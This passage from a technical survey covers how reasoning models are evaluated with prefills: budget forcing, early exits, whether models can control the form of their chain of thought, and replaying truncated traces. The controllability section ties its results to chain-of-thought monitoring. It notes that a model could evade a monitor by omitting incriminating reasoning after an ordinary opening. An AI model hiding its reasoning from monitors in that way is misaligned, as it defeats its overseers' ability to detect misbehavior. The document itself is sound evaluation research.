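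On AIME 2024 under the same settings, 9% changed from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong. Two unrelated sets of runs would show the same pattern, so these figures are no evidence that forcing had an effect. Across the tests, the learned token helped where "Wait" already helped and brought no significant benefit elsewhere.

The gains on GSM8K depend on how the answers are scored. The model had to put its final answer in a box, and a script that accepted only boxed answers gave 66.0% without forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. For the higher figures above, a second language model judged the answers the script couldn't read. "Wait" made the model less likely to use the box, so the strict script shows a three-point loss instead of the actual two-point gain. The script also shows a 15-point gain for the learned token instead of under 6, partly because the token's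 training had rewarded boxed answers.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, forced distilled DeepSeek models much harder, with up to 20 continuations and a limit of 32,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, the smallest model's average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens as the number of continuations rose, and accuracy fell steadily. These are the percentages correct without and with forcing, averaged over 128 samples per question (LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems):

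| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 → 24.6 | 23.6 → 19.9 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 19.2 → 17.7 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 35.1 | 50.7 → 47.8 | 37.9 → 36.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 → 70.2 | 52.8 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.8 | 51.5 → 51.9 |

Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that budget forcing doesn't suit models of this kind. Their table supports this for the two smaller models, but the largest gained slightly on three of the four tests.

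In the case they describe in detail, the smallest model solves a geometry problem and reaches the right answer, 113, after 9,287 tokens. The first two forced continuations confirm it. After the third, the model tries another method, runs into contradictions and ends with 15. They argue that a reasoning model already checks its work before it stops, so a further "Wait" encourages it to reconsider what it had already settled. Wu found similar instability in s1-32B. Adding one "Wait" led it to solve one AIME problem, but adding two led it to get that problem wrong and solve a different one. An evaluator who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell from the procedure which continuation to keep.

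On AIME 2024, Ringel and colleagues found that adding "Wait" did not change the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score, whereas Aghajohari and colleagues found that it lowered the score by almost five points. Different token limits probably explain the discrepancy. The model's ordinary reasoning averaged about 17,000 tokens, but Ringel and colleagues stopped it at 9,216, so many of their runs would have reached the limit before the model tried to stop and triggered a "Wait". An evaluator should report how many cues the software inserted as well as how many it was allowed to insert.

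Nogueira and colleagues tried budget forcing on AIME 2025 and found little practical benefit. A 14-billion-parameter model roughly matched its ordinary accuracy, and a 70-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse.

### Extra tokens without a blocked stop

More reasoning can still help the same models if they aren't forced to continue after they try to stop. The main method in *The Markovian Thinker*, called Delethink, lets the model's reasoning reach about 8,000 tokens, then deletes roughly half of it. The model continues from the question, a short piece of the opening and the last 4,000 or so tokens, and the cut is repeated each time the text reaches the limit. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that hiding the total length from the model makes it less likely to stop.

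On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.4% normally, 50.1% with "Wait" and 64.1% with Delethink. The comparison gives accuracy but not token counts, so it can't show which method uses tokens more efficiently. It does show that these models could benefit from more reasoning. The effect of the extra text seems to depend on whether it begins in the middle of the work or after the model has finished.

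Zavidnyi and colleagues studied models that stop early because of their training. Reinforcement learning usually cuts each practice attempt off at a fixed length and gives no reward if the model hasn't answered by then. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B this way, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained model scored 35 percentage points higher on AIME than the original. With 64,000 tokens available, it scored 30 points lower than the original and used only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the original.

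Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried to restore the lost ability by making the model keep reasoning. They removed its end-of-thinking token and answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. This added about 2,600 tokens per question. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5 on LiveCodeBench. They infer that the training had compressed the reasoning itself and hadn't merely taught the model to stop sooner.

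The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Even with forcing, the trained model wrote fewer than 8,000 tokens per AIME problem on average, far short of the length at which the original model did well. "Wait" may be a weak way to restart long reasoning. At the 4,000-token limit, forcing lowered AIME accuracy by 36 points, probably because the forced text used up the tokens the model needed for its answer.

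### Closing the reasoning early

An evaluator can also do the opposite and insert the end-of-thinking token while the model is still reasoning. An answer should come next, but the model may keep reasoning. Tarunokusumo and Cunha saw their model keep correcting itself after the prompt for a final answer, until it ran out of tokens. Wu had to exclude one model from the test of shorter reasoning because it didn't stop.

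Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, measured how often this happens with two methods for ending reasoning early. DEER tries an answer whenever the model writes "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the model is confident enough. DynaSoR tries answers at fixed intervals and stops the reasoning when they agree. Both methods stop the reasoning by inserting the end-of-thinking token. Koh and colleagues counted the responses in which the model later produced that token again, as though its reasoning had only just ended.

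Four models were tested on four sets of math problems and GPQA Diamond. The average rate was below 3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model and for Qwen3-14B. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 16% with DEER and 28% with DynaSoR, while QwQ-32B, another Qwen reasoning model, averaged 34% with DEER and 23% with DynaSoR. Size alone can't explain these differences, since the two 14-billion-parameter models had such different rates.

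On MATH500, the larger DeepSeek model never produced the second token when it had ended its reasoning by itself. The token became more common as the early exit removed more of the reasoning, reaching about 40% when the exit removed at least nine tenths.

The text before the second token looks like the missing reasoning. In the affected AIME responses under DEER, the model typically wrote 4,674 tokens before the second token, using "Wait" 22 times, and then wrote a 463-token answer without using it. Across the benchmarks, the text before the second token tended to be longer when the exit had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67.

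Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were giving too little weight to the inserted token. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which gives each one a score and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Koh and colleagues added a constant $\alpha$ to the inserted token's score while the model wrote its answer, which multiplies that token's weight relative to any other by $e^{\alpha}$. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they used $\alpha=4$, a factor of about 55.

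With DEER, this cut the rate of resumed reasoning from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer from 1,252 to 667 tokens, while accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. With DynaSoR, the rate fell from 28.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 74.0% to 70.0%. QwQ-32B changed less, and it produced the token again in 60% of responses even when it had skipped the reasoning stage. Koh and colleagues therefore attribute much of its behavior to a habit learned in training.

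Judging by the remedy's effect on accuracy, the resumed reasoning had been helping the model reach right answers. Among the 99 MATH500 responses in which the DeepSeek model had gone on reasoning after a DEER exit, the extra attention lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%. Among 44 such responses on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 84% to 68%. In the remaining responses on both tests, it rose by two to three points. When a model is blocked from stopping, by contrast, it has often already finished, and the extra text can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

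A simpler fix worked about as well. When the software wrote a phrase introducing the answer just before the inserted token, the rate fell to 0.1%, with accuracy at 74.6%. Banning the end-of-thinking token during the answer cut the measured rate to zero because the model could no longer produce the second token, but its answers grew to 2,189 tokens on average and accuracy fell to 69.4%. An evaluator who checked only for the second token would have missed both problems.

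### Choosing a comparison for a forced score

The best comparison for a forced score is the answer the same run would have given at its first stop. The evaluator can save the reasoning up to that point and continue it twice, once with the stop allowed and once without. Because both continuations share the same beginning, any difference between them comes from forcing or from the randomness of sampling. The evaluator can also count overturned and repaired answers directly.

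A gain over the first stop doesn't show that forcing was a good use of the extra tokens. To show that, the evaluator needs to compare forcing with another use of the same number of tokens, such as a majority vote over fresh attempts by the same model. At the lengths in *The Markovian Thinker*, two forced runs of 25,000 tokens use about as many tokens as three ordinary runs of 17,000.

Scores from forced continuation are comparable only if the cue, the number of continuations, the token limit and the scoring are the same. In the GSM8K test by Ringel and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 76.1% when told to critique its previous step and try again, two points below its score without forcing. "Wait" raised the score by two points, and the learned token raised it by almost six. Results with "Wait" also don't apply to simply banning the stopping token, because the model then generates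 the next word itself.

If one model's score comes from a forced run, in which it was kept from stopping, and another's comes from an ordinary run, the gap between them reflects the difference in procedure as well as any difference between the models. A forced score also doesn't estimate the model's accuracy for users, who get the answer it gives when it first stops. Responses that are naturally long aren't directly comparable to forced ones either, because they tend to come from harder problems and from runs in which the model had not yet settled on an answer.

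## Keeping to a given structure: starting it and sustaining it

An evaluator can use a prefill to set the form of the reasoning as well as its line of thought. The prefill might be in Spanish, or have "1." before its first sentence, and the evaluator then checks whether the model continues the same way. Structure adherence is how closely the continuation follows a form set by an instruction or the prefill. This includes omission tasks, in which the instruction tells the model to leave something out of its reasoning, such as a particular word.

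A model has to start a form and then sustain it, and it can fail at either. If $c_i$ means that sentence $i$ has the required form, the probability that the model keeps the form for $n$ sentences is

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n)=P(c_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n}P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Suppose two hypothetical models are each asked to number twenty sentences. Model A numbers the first sentence in only 1 run in 400, but once it has started, it has a 99% chance of numbering each later sentence. It completes the task in about 1 run in 480. Model B always numbers the first sentence but has a 30% chance of dropping the numbering at each later one, so it completes the task in about 1 run in 880. An evaluator who only counts successes would conclude that neither model can do the task. If the evaluator supplies the first numbered sentence, Model A succeeds in 83% of runs, while Model B still succeeds in only about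 1 in 880.

### Instructions that work in answers but not in reasoning

Reasoning models often follow an instruction about form in their answers but not in their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open-weight models 300 questions, each with one instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set phrase, use only capitals, leave out commas or write in JSON. For comparison, the same models also had to write out their working in the visible answer and follow the instruction there. On average, they complied 57.3% of the time in the answer and 15.6% in the reasoning. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which complied most often in answers, fell from 78.7% to 25.0%. No model reasoned in capitals or in JSON, although gpt-oss-120b managed JSON in 75% of its answers.

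Even the 15.6% probably includes some compliance by chance. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, which these models usually use anyway when reasoning about an English question. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limit so that gpt-oss-120b would meet it about 20% of the time without any instruction. Language is the only form where a model clearly did well, since DeepSeek-R1 complied with every language instruction.

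*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger set of tests called CoT-Control. One instruction is to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this 5% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so the failures didn't come from misunderstanding.

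OpenAI calls this good news because people or other models can monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. A model that could shape its reasoning at will might hide those signs. OpenAI also notes that the tests are only a proxy, because following an instruction isn't the same as evading a monitor.

Not every model fails. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any newer model, and that nobody had noticed because CoT-Control didn't exist when the model came out. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, gave twelve open-weight models eight tasks and found large differences between models and between tasks. These are the scores of five of the models on four of the tasks, where 1 means full compliance:

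| Model | Capitals only | Spanish | Numbered sentences | Word left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

A single average would hide most of this. Across the twelve models, scores on the six tasks that add something or change the style were positively correlated (0.61 on average), as were scores on the two omission tasks (0.74). The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29. With only twelve models, these figures are imprecise, but they don't support the idea of one general ability to control reasoning.

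### Raising the rates with a little training

In *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability*, a study for the evaluation organization METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested how much fine-tuning could raise these low rates. He edited ordinary reasoning from four open-weight models to comply with the ReasonIF instructions, for instance by putting every letter in capitals, and trained each model on 240 of the edited examples. On CoT-Control, whose instructions are mostly different, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Only one instruction was very similar in both sets, and leaving it out reduced the gain from 5.9 percentage points to 5.0.

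Nishimura-Gasparian infers that the ability was already latent in the models, since so few examples are unlikely to teach a new skill. That seems right, though 8.8% is still a low rate. The edited examples also had the required form, such as capitals or French, from the first word, so the training may have worked partly by weakening the models' usual opening.

In the transcripts, the models sometimes failed to start the required structure and sometimes failed to sustain it. When gpt-oss-120b was told to reason in French, it wrote that it should use French but never did. When it was told to put "meow" between its words, it considered the idea but never began. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b began alternating capital and small letters as instructed, then drifted back to normal writing. In another run, it avoided the word "overlap" until the very end of its reasoning. The trained version of gpt-oss-120b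 inserted "meow" as told but did no coherent reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian also found that Kimi and Qwen3.5 models very often discuss the instruction while they reason. This may explain some of the zeros on word omission, because a model that writes "I must not use the word *overlap*" has already failed. Both Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.00 on that task in the twelve-model comparison.

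Prompts also affect the measured rates, as Arun Jose argued in September 2026 in *CoT controllability evals seem very under-elicited*. Van Deventer and colleagues cite it for the finding that stronger prompts and worked examples raise those rates.

Ordinary training can raise or lower the rates. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that one small OLMo model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over reasoning. The scores of OpenAI's own models had already risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2.

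### The near-certain "Okay"

Van Deventer and colleagues traced many of the failures to the first token of the reasoning. With no instruction about form, Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a probability of 99.89% at that point, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think gives it 99.52%. Adding an instruction that "Okay" would violate, such as to reason in Spanish or in capitals, lowered these figures only to 99.40% and 98.48%, averaged over four tasks. Most of the lost probability went to "Alright". GLM-5.2 is less rigid. Its most common opening, "The question", appeared in 77.7% of responses without an instruction and 30.0% with one.

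The instructions had only a small effect. For four tasks in which the first token has to comply, Van Deventer and colleagues took failed responses and located the token where each first broke the rule. In about 98% of them, that was the first token. They then computed the probabilities at that point with and without the instruction. In both models and on every task, the instruction raised the total probability of the compliant tokens, but the average total stayed below 0.25%, so the model would start compliantly in fewer than 1 run in 400.

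After the wrong start, the model keeps writing ordinary English prose. Van Deventer and colleagues suggest that a noncompliant opening may set a pattern that the rest of the reasoning follows. If so, a compliant opening should set one too.

### One compliant token

To test this, they prefilled the reasoning with the first tokens of a compliant text about the same question, from none up to 64. They ran each length with and without the instruction, on 30 questions per task with five samples each, and scored only the continuation. Three tasks add something: a marker word such as BEEP before every sentence, a marker after every sentence, or a number for each sentence. Three change the style: capitals, Spanish, or leetspeak, in which digits replace certain letters. The two omission tasks are to avoid a given word and to avoid the first person. These are the scores with the instruction present:

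| Task | Qwen3-32B, no prefill | 1 token | 64 tokens | OLMo-3.1-32B, no prefill | 1 token | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker before sentences | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Numbered sentences | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Marker after sentences | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Capitals only | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Leetspeak | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
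| Spanish | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Word left out | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No first person | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Prefilling one token raises Qwen3-32B's average score over the eight tasks from 0.06 to 0.42 and OLMo's from 0.03 to 0.40. It helps only on the tasks where the first token has to be unusual. It doesn't help on the three tasks that require ending sentences in BEEP, avoiding a word, or avoiding the first person, because reasoning that follows those rules can still begin with the usual "Okay".

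A 64-token prefill gives the model several sentences to follow. At that length, Qwen3-32B scores above 0.7 on everything except word omission. OLMo doesn't, and it seems to have trouble sustaining a form rather than starting one. It scores only 0.47 on numbered sentences, even though the prefill has already started the numbering.

A prefill of any length hardly changes compliance on word-omission tasks. One plausible reason is that the prefill contains nothing to imitate. A few numbered sentences are an obvious pattern, but 64 tokens without the word "overlap" look like any other text. Scoring also widens the gap between omission tasks and tasks that require a marker. Marker tasks are scored by the fraction of sentences that comply, whereas a single slip on an omission task gives a score of zero. A model that gets 99 sentences in 100 right would score 0.99 for adding a marker, but would average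 about 0.37 on an omission task with 100 sentences of reasoning, because $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$.

A short prefill may hurt a model that can already start a form. GLM-5.2 averaged 0.63 with the instruction alone, 0.52 with one compliant token prefilled and 0.70 with 64. On numbered sentences, one token lowered its score from 0.77 to 0.05, and Van Deventer and colleagues don't explain the drop. In another of their experiments on the same tasks, the model averaged only 0.50 with the instruction alone, so differences of about 0.1 mean little for it, but the drop on numbered sentences is far larger.

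### Banning the usual opening

A prefill removes the usual opening and adds a compliant one. To separate these changes, Van Deventer and colleagues banned "Okay" and "Alright" at the first position only and let the model choose something else. Average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo-3.1-32B.

They also put a worked example of compliant reasoning in the user's message. With examples alone, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.26 and OLMo only 0.06, and adding the ban raised these to 0.490 and 0.374. For OLMo, the combined gain is considerably larger than the sum of the two separate gains. An example seems to show the model what to write, but the model can't follow it while "Okay" takes nearly all the probability. On capitals and leetspeak, Qwen3-32B scored 0.03 and 0.01 with examples alone, and 0.78 and 0.65 with the ban added.

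Combining the ban with an example didn't always help. Qwen3-32B did better on markers after sentences with the example alone (0.69) than with both (0.38). That fits the explanation from the opening, since "Okay" never interfered with that task, but it doesn't explain why the ban lowered the score. OLMo wrote more Spanish under the ban alone (0.78) than with an example added (0.44), which is harder to explain.

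A single prefilled token raised Qwen3-32B's score on numbered sentences to 0.79, but banning "Okay" did not help. The model scored 0.01 or less in all four conditions, with or without the ban and the example. When it couldn't start with "Okay", it presumably chose another opening without a number.

The ban also moves the model far from its natural behavior. When Qwen3-32B had an instruction to follow, it gave "Okay" and "Alright" a combined probability of 99.84%, so blocking them multiplies the probability of every other opening by roughly 600. The scores under the ban therefore don't estimate how often a user would see the model comply.

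### Following the instruction or copying the pattern

When told to reason in Spanish, Qwen3-32B almost never does, but given the same instruction and one prefilled Spanish token, it writes nearly all the rest in Spanish. One might argue that the model is able to reason in Spanish, because it generated that text itself while working on a question. On this argument, the opening must have been what stopped it before, and the model can follow the instruction.

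Most of these steps are well supported. The model does fail without a prefill, although better prompts reduce the failure. The score excludes the evaluator's text, so the Spanish it counts is the model's own. The compliance score does not depend on the answer, so it does not show whether the reasoning is any good. The first-token probabilities and the ban both support the claim that the opening was an obstacle.

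The last step doesn't follow, because high compliance after a prefill may only mean that the model copies a pattern. Spanish text usually continues in Spanish, and a model would very likely continue it in Spanish without being told to, just as it extends a numbered list that someone else began. The same tendency could keep a model on a wrong line of thought, so it isn't evidence of control.

The way to tell copying from following is to cross the two factors, running the prefill with and without the instruction and the instruction with and without the prefill. The numbers in this table are invented:

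| Imaginary model | Neither | Instruction only | Prefill only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the pattern | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Follows the instruction once started | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Does some of each | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

An evaluator who ran only "instruction only" and "both" would get 0.02 and 0.86 from all three models and couldn't tell them apart. The "prefill only" column separates them. Write $S_{pi}$ for the score, with $p=1$ if there is a prefill and $i=1$ if there is an instruction. How much more the instruction achieves once the form has started is

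$$(S_{11}-S_{10})-(S_{01}-S_{00})$$

This comes to 0.00 for the model that copies, 0.74 for the one that follows and 0.34 for the mixture.

Van Deventer and colleagues ran all four combinations of instruction and prefill, and on average the instruction raised compliance beyond what the prefill achieved alone, which is evidence that the model wasn't only copying. But their task-by-task scores for prefills cover only the runs with the instruction, so we can't tell from them how much of the Spanish result, for example, is copying. The amount probably varies by task, since one Spanish word nearly determines the language of what follows, while a single BEEP gives the model little reason to write BEEP before every later sentence without an instruction to do so.

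For Spanish, banning "Okay" and "Alright" gives cleaner evidence because it gives the model no pattern to copy. With the ban and no example in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 0.51 on Spanish and OLMo scored 0.78. The questions were in English, so the instruction is the only likely source of the Spanish.

Crossing the instruction with the prefill works badly when the prefill alone already produces a score near 1. The instruction can then barely raise the score, so a model that would have followed it looks the same as one that only copies. Shorter prefills help. It also helps to prefill sentences that start with BEEP while the instruction asks for DING, because a model that switches to DING can't be copying the prefill.

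Whether a model fails to start a structure or to sustain it affects how reassuring low scores on these benchmarks are. Van Deventer and colleagues point out that a model can mislead a monitor without an unusual opening, by beginning with "Okay" and leaving out the incriminating part later. If a model fails the capitals test only because it can't avoid opening with "Okay", the failure is weak evidence about its ability to conceal something. They also found no consistent relation between compliance and how well a monitor could read the models' reasoning. In one test, the monitor had to identify the theorems a model used on physics questions. Models that did well on the six addition and style tasks tended to be easier to read there, while models that did well on omission tended to be harder. But all twelve models scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on that test, so there was little variation to correlate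 with compliance.

### How far an opening carries into length and style

The opening also affects how long a model reasons. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied three distilled DeepSeek models, which nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Their reasoning is much longer on average when it begins with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it begins with "To" or "First", even when the evaluator forces the opening.

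The obvious explanation is that "Okay" leads to a chattier second sentence, which leads to a chattier third. To test it, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of existing reasoning, changed only the first token, kept the other 199 and let the model continue. If the opening worked only through the text that followed it, the change should have made no difference. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens still to come on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems:

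| Model | Began with "Okay" or "Alright" | Same text, now "First" | Began with "To" or "First" | Same text, now "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

Changing one token 199 tokens back cut the remaining reasoning by half or more in all three models. The effect in the other direction ranged from less than twofold in the 7-billion-parameter model to more than tenfold in the smallest. The effect was weaker on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the same kind of change shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%.

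Shorter reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by at most about three points. On the harder MATH-500 problems, changing a short opening to "Okay" raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, depending on the model. An opening that an evaluator chose for its form can therefore change the score on the problem.

Liu and colleagues then looked for where the first token still mattered by comparing the next-token probabilities under "First" and "Okay" at every position, keeping the rest of the text the same. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Blocking the model's attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions shrank the gap in length by 51% to 96%. So the first token seems to keep influencing the model directly at a small number of positions, some of them well into the reasoning. All three models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and other families may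 behave differently.

If they behave the same way, compliance scores are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect length. A ban on "Okay" might shorten the reasoning, which would give the model fewer chances to fail an omission task. Qwen3-32B's score for avoiding the first person rose from 0.14 to 0.47 under the ban, and part of that gain could come from writing less. Reporting each continuation's length next to its compliance score would help show whether it did.

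A word like "Okay" may have such effects because models have learned which texts begin that way. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a test of this idea on base models. When "Chicken" replaced "Okay" in the training data, it took over much of the role of "Okay" as an opening, and accuracy with "Chicken" rose from 2.0% to 37.5%. The effect evidently depends less on the word's meaning than on the texts in which the word appears.

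The same work measured how long the effect of such a cue lasts by comparing the model's internal state with its states on reference documents and counting how many of the closest matches were reasoning texts. Right after the cue, the share was 92%, against 59% without it. About a thousand tokens later, the effect was weaker but still present, at 71% against 64%. A cue at the second paragraph still had a clear effect 256 tokens later, but a cue at the fourth paragraph had no measurable effect.

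There is less evidence on style. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) give an example in which they started Kimi-K3's reasoning on a physics problem with the first sentence of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on the same problem. Kimi-K3 worded the rest of its reasoning differently, but its visible answer began with the same heading and nearly the same two sentences as Opus's. One example can't show how often this happens or whether it happens with other models.

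## How much of the answer is already in the model's own partial reasoning

In the structure experiments, evaluators supplied openings that the model would rarely write. An evaluator can also prefill a truncated copy of the reasoning the model itself wrote for the same question. Because this text is on-policy, unfamiliar wording can't explain what the model does next. The evaluator learns how much the answer depends on the removed reasoning.

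### Cutting a trace and replaying it

The evaluator lets the model answer a question normally, saves its complete reasoning (the trace), and cuts the trace at set points, such as after 20, 40, 60 and 80% of its tokens. Each shortened trace then goes back into an open reasoning block after the same question. The evaluator can force an answer by adding the end-of-thinking token and a cue such as "The answer is", or let the model keep reasoning until it answers. Repeating this many times from the same cut gives a distribution over answers. Forced answers to multiple-choice questions need no repetition, because the evaluator can read the probability of each option's letter directly.

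Forcing and continuing measure different things. Write $x$ for the question, $r_t$ for the first $t$ tokens of the trace, $c$ for the closing token and cue, and $s$ for any way the reasoning might run to its end. The probabilities of an answer $a$ when forced ($F_t$) and after continuing ($C_t$) are

$$F_t(a)=P(a\mid x,r_t,c)\qquad C_t(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid x,r_t)\,P(a\mid x,r_t,s)$$

$F_t$ describes the answer the model can give from its reasoning so far, and $C_t$ describes the answer it is likely to reach if it continues. Halfway through a long multiplication, $F_t$ may be spread over many numbers while $C_t$ is almost entirely on the correct one.

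Averaged over many traces cut at the same token count, $C_t$ equals the model's ordinary answer frequencies, however early or late the cut. This is because the model draws the new ending from the same distribution as the original one. So accuracy after continuing doesn't rise, on average, as the evaluator replays more of the model's own trace. (For cuts at a percentage of the trace this is only approximate, because the position of the cut depends on how long the trace turned out to be.)

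When a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, its accuracy usually rises with the amount of reasoning it has done. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B at fixed points and made it answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test with ten options per question. The model got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, compared with 76.8% when it finished reasoning. If they had let it continue reasoning from each point, it would have scored about 76.8% every time.

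These figures include runs that had already finished, scored on their own answers. Leaving them out would distort the curve, because the runs still going at a late cut tend to be the hard ones. On GPQA Diamond, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs were still reasoning at 8,192 tokens.

### An example with invented frequencies

Suppose a model works through a math problem and ends with 42. The evaluator cuts this one trace at four points, then forces 100 answers and samples 100 continuations from each:

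| Cut at | Forced: 36 | Forced: 42 | Forced: other | Continued: 36 | Continued: 42 | Continued: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| 40% | 65 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| 60% | 20 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 97 | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 |

The forced answers suggest that something between the 40% and 60% points of the trace changed the model's answer from 36 to 42. If the evaluator had stopped the model at 40%, it would probably have answered 36. But the continuations suggest that at 20% the model was already likely to reach 42 if it kept reasoning, although it couldn't yet state that answer.

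Neither set of columns shows when the model settled on an answer. As Carlon and colleagues put it, forced answers measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided." The continuations also need a baseline with 0% of the trace prefilled. If the model reaches 42 in 75% of fresh attempts, the first fifth of this trace had no visible effect. The rise from 75% to 80% is within sampling error for 100 runs, and another trace for the same problem might show a shift at a different point or not at all. The frequencies also don't show that 42 is correct, since a model converging on a wrong answer could produce the same table.

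### Early answering and its controls

Forcing answers from shortened reasoning goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who called it early answering. They wanted to know whether reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model writes it after the conclusion is already certain. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. They then cut each chain after every sentence and asked for the answer. (The shortened chain sat in an earlier turn, so the prefill proper was the opening of the answer.)

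On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Answers that depend on the chain aren't necessarily more accurate. Answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, depended on the chain more than those on any other test except AQuA, but the chain raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one percentage point.

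Those chains averaged four sentences. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues applied the method to the much longer traces of three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and read the probabilities of the answer letters. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. It rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace.

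A longer prefill could help for reasons unrelated to its content, so Ballon and colleagues compared each trace with three substitutes of the same length. Random tokens test the effect of length alone, a trace from another question tests the general style of reasoning, and the original tokens in shuffled order test the vocabulary. These are the changes in accuracy at full length, compared with no reasoning, across all five models and both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro:

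| Text in the reasoning block | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the gain therefore depends on the trace being about the question and in its original order. The small gain from shuffled text may come only from frequent mentions of the right option. Many traces contain a plain statement of the answer near the end, and the controls don't separate its effect from that of useful reasoning.

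The way an answer is forced can also distort the result. Qwen3-8B became less accurate between 90% and 100% of the trace, which Ballon and colleagues attributed to formatting rather than overthinking. In 27% of its traces, the model used a command that puts the final answer in a box, and this biased the forced letter toward "A". An evaluator can catch such faults by forcing an answer at the end of the complete trace and comparing it with the answer the model gave naturally. When Carlon and colleagues did this, the two answers agreed in 98.3% to 100% of cases.

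### Continuing from several points

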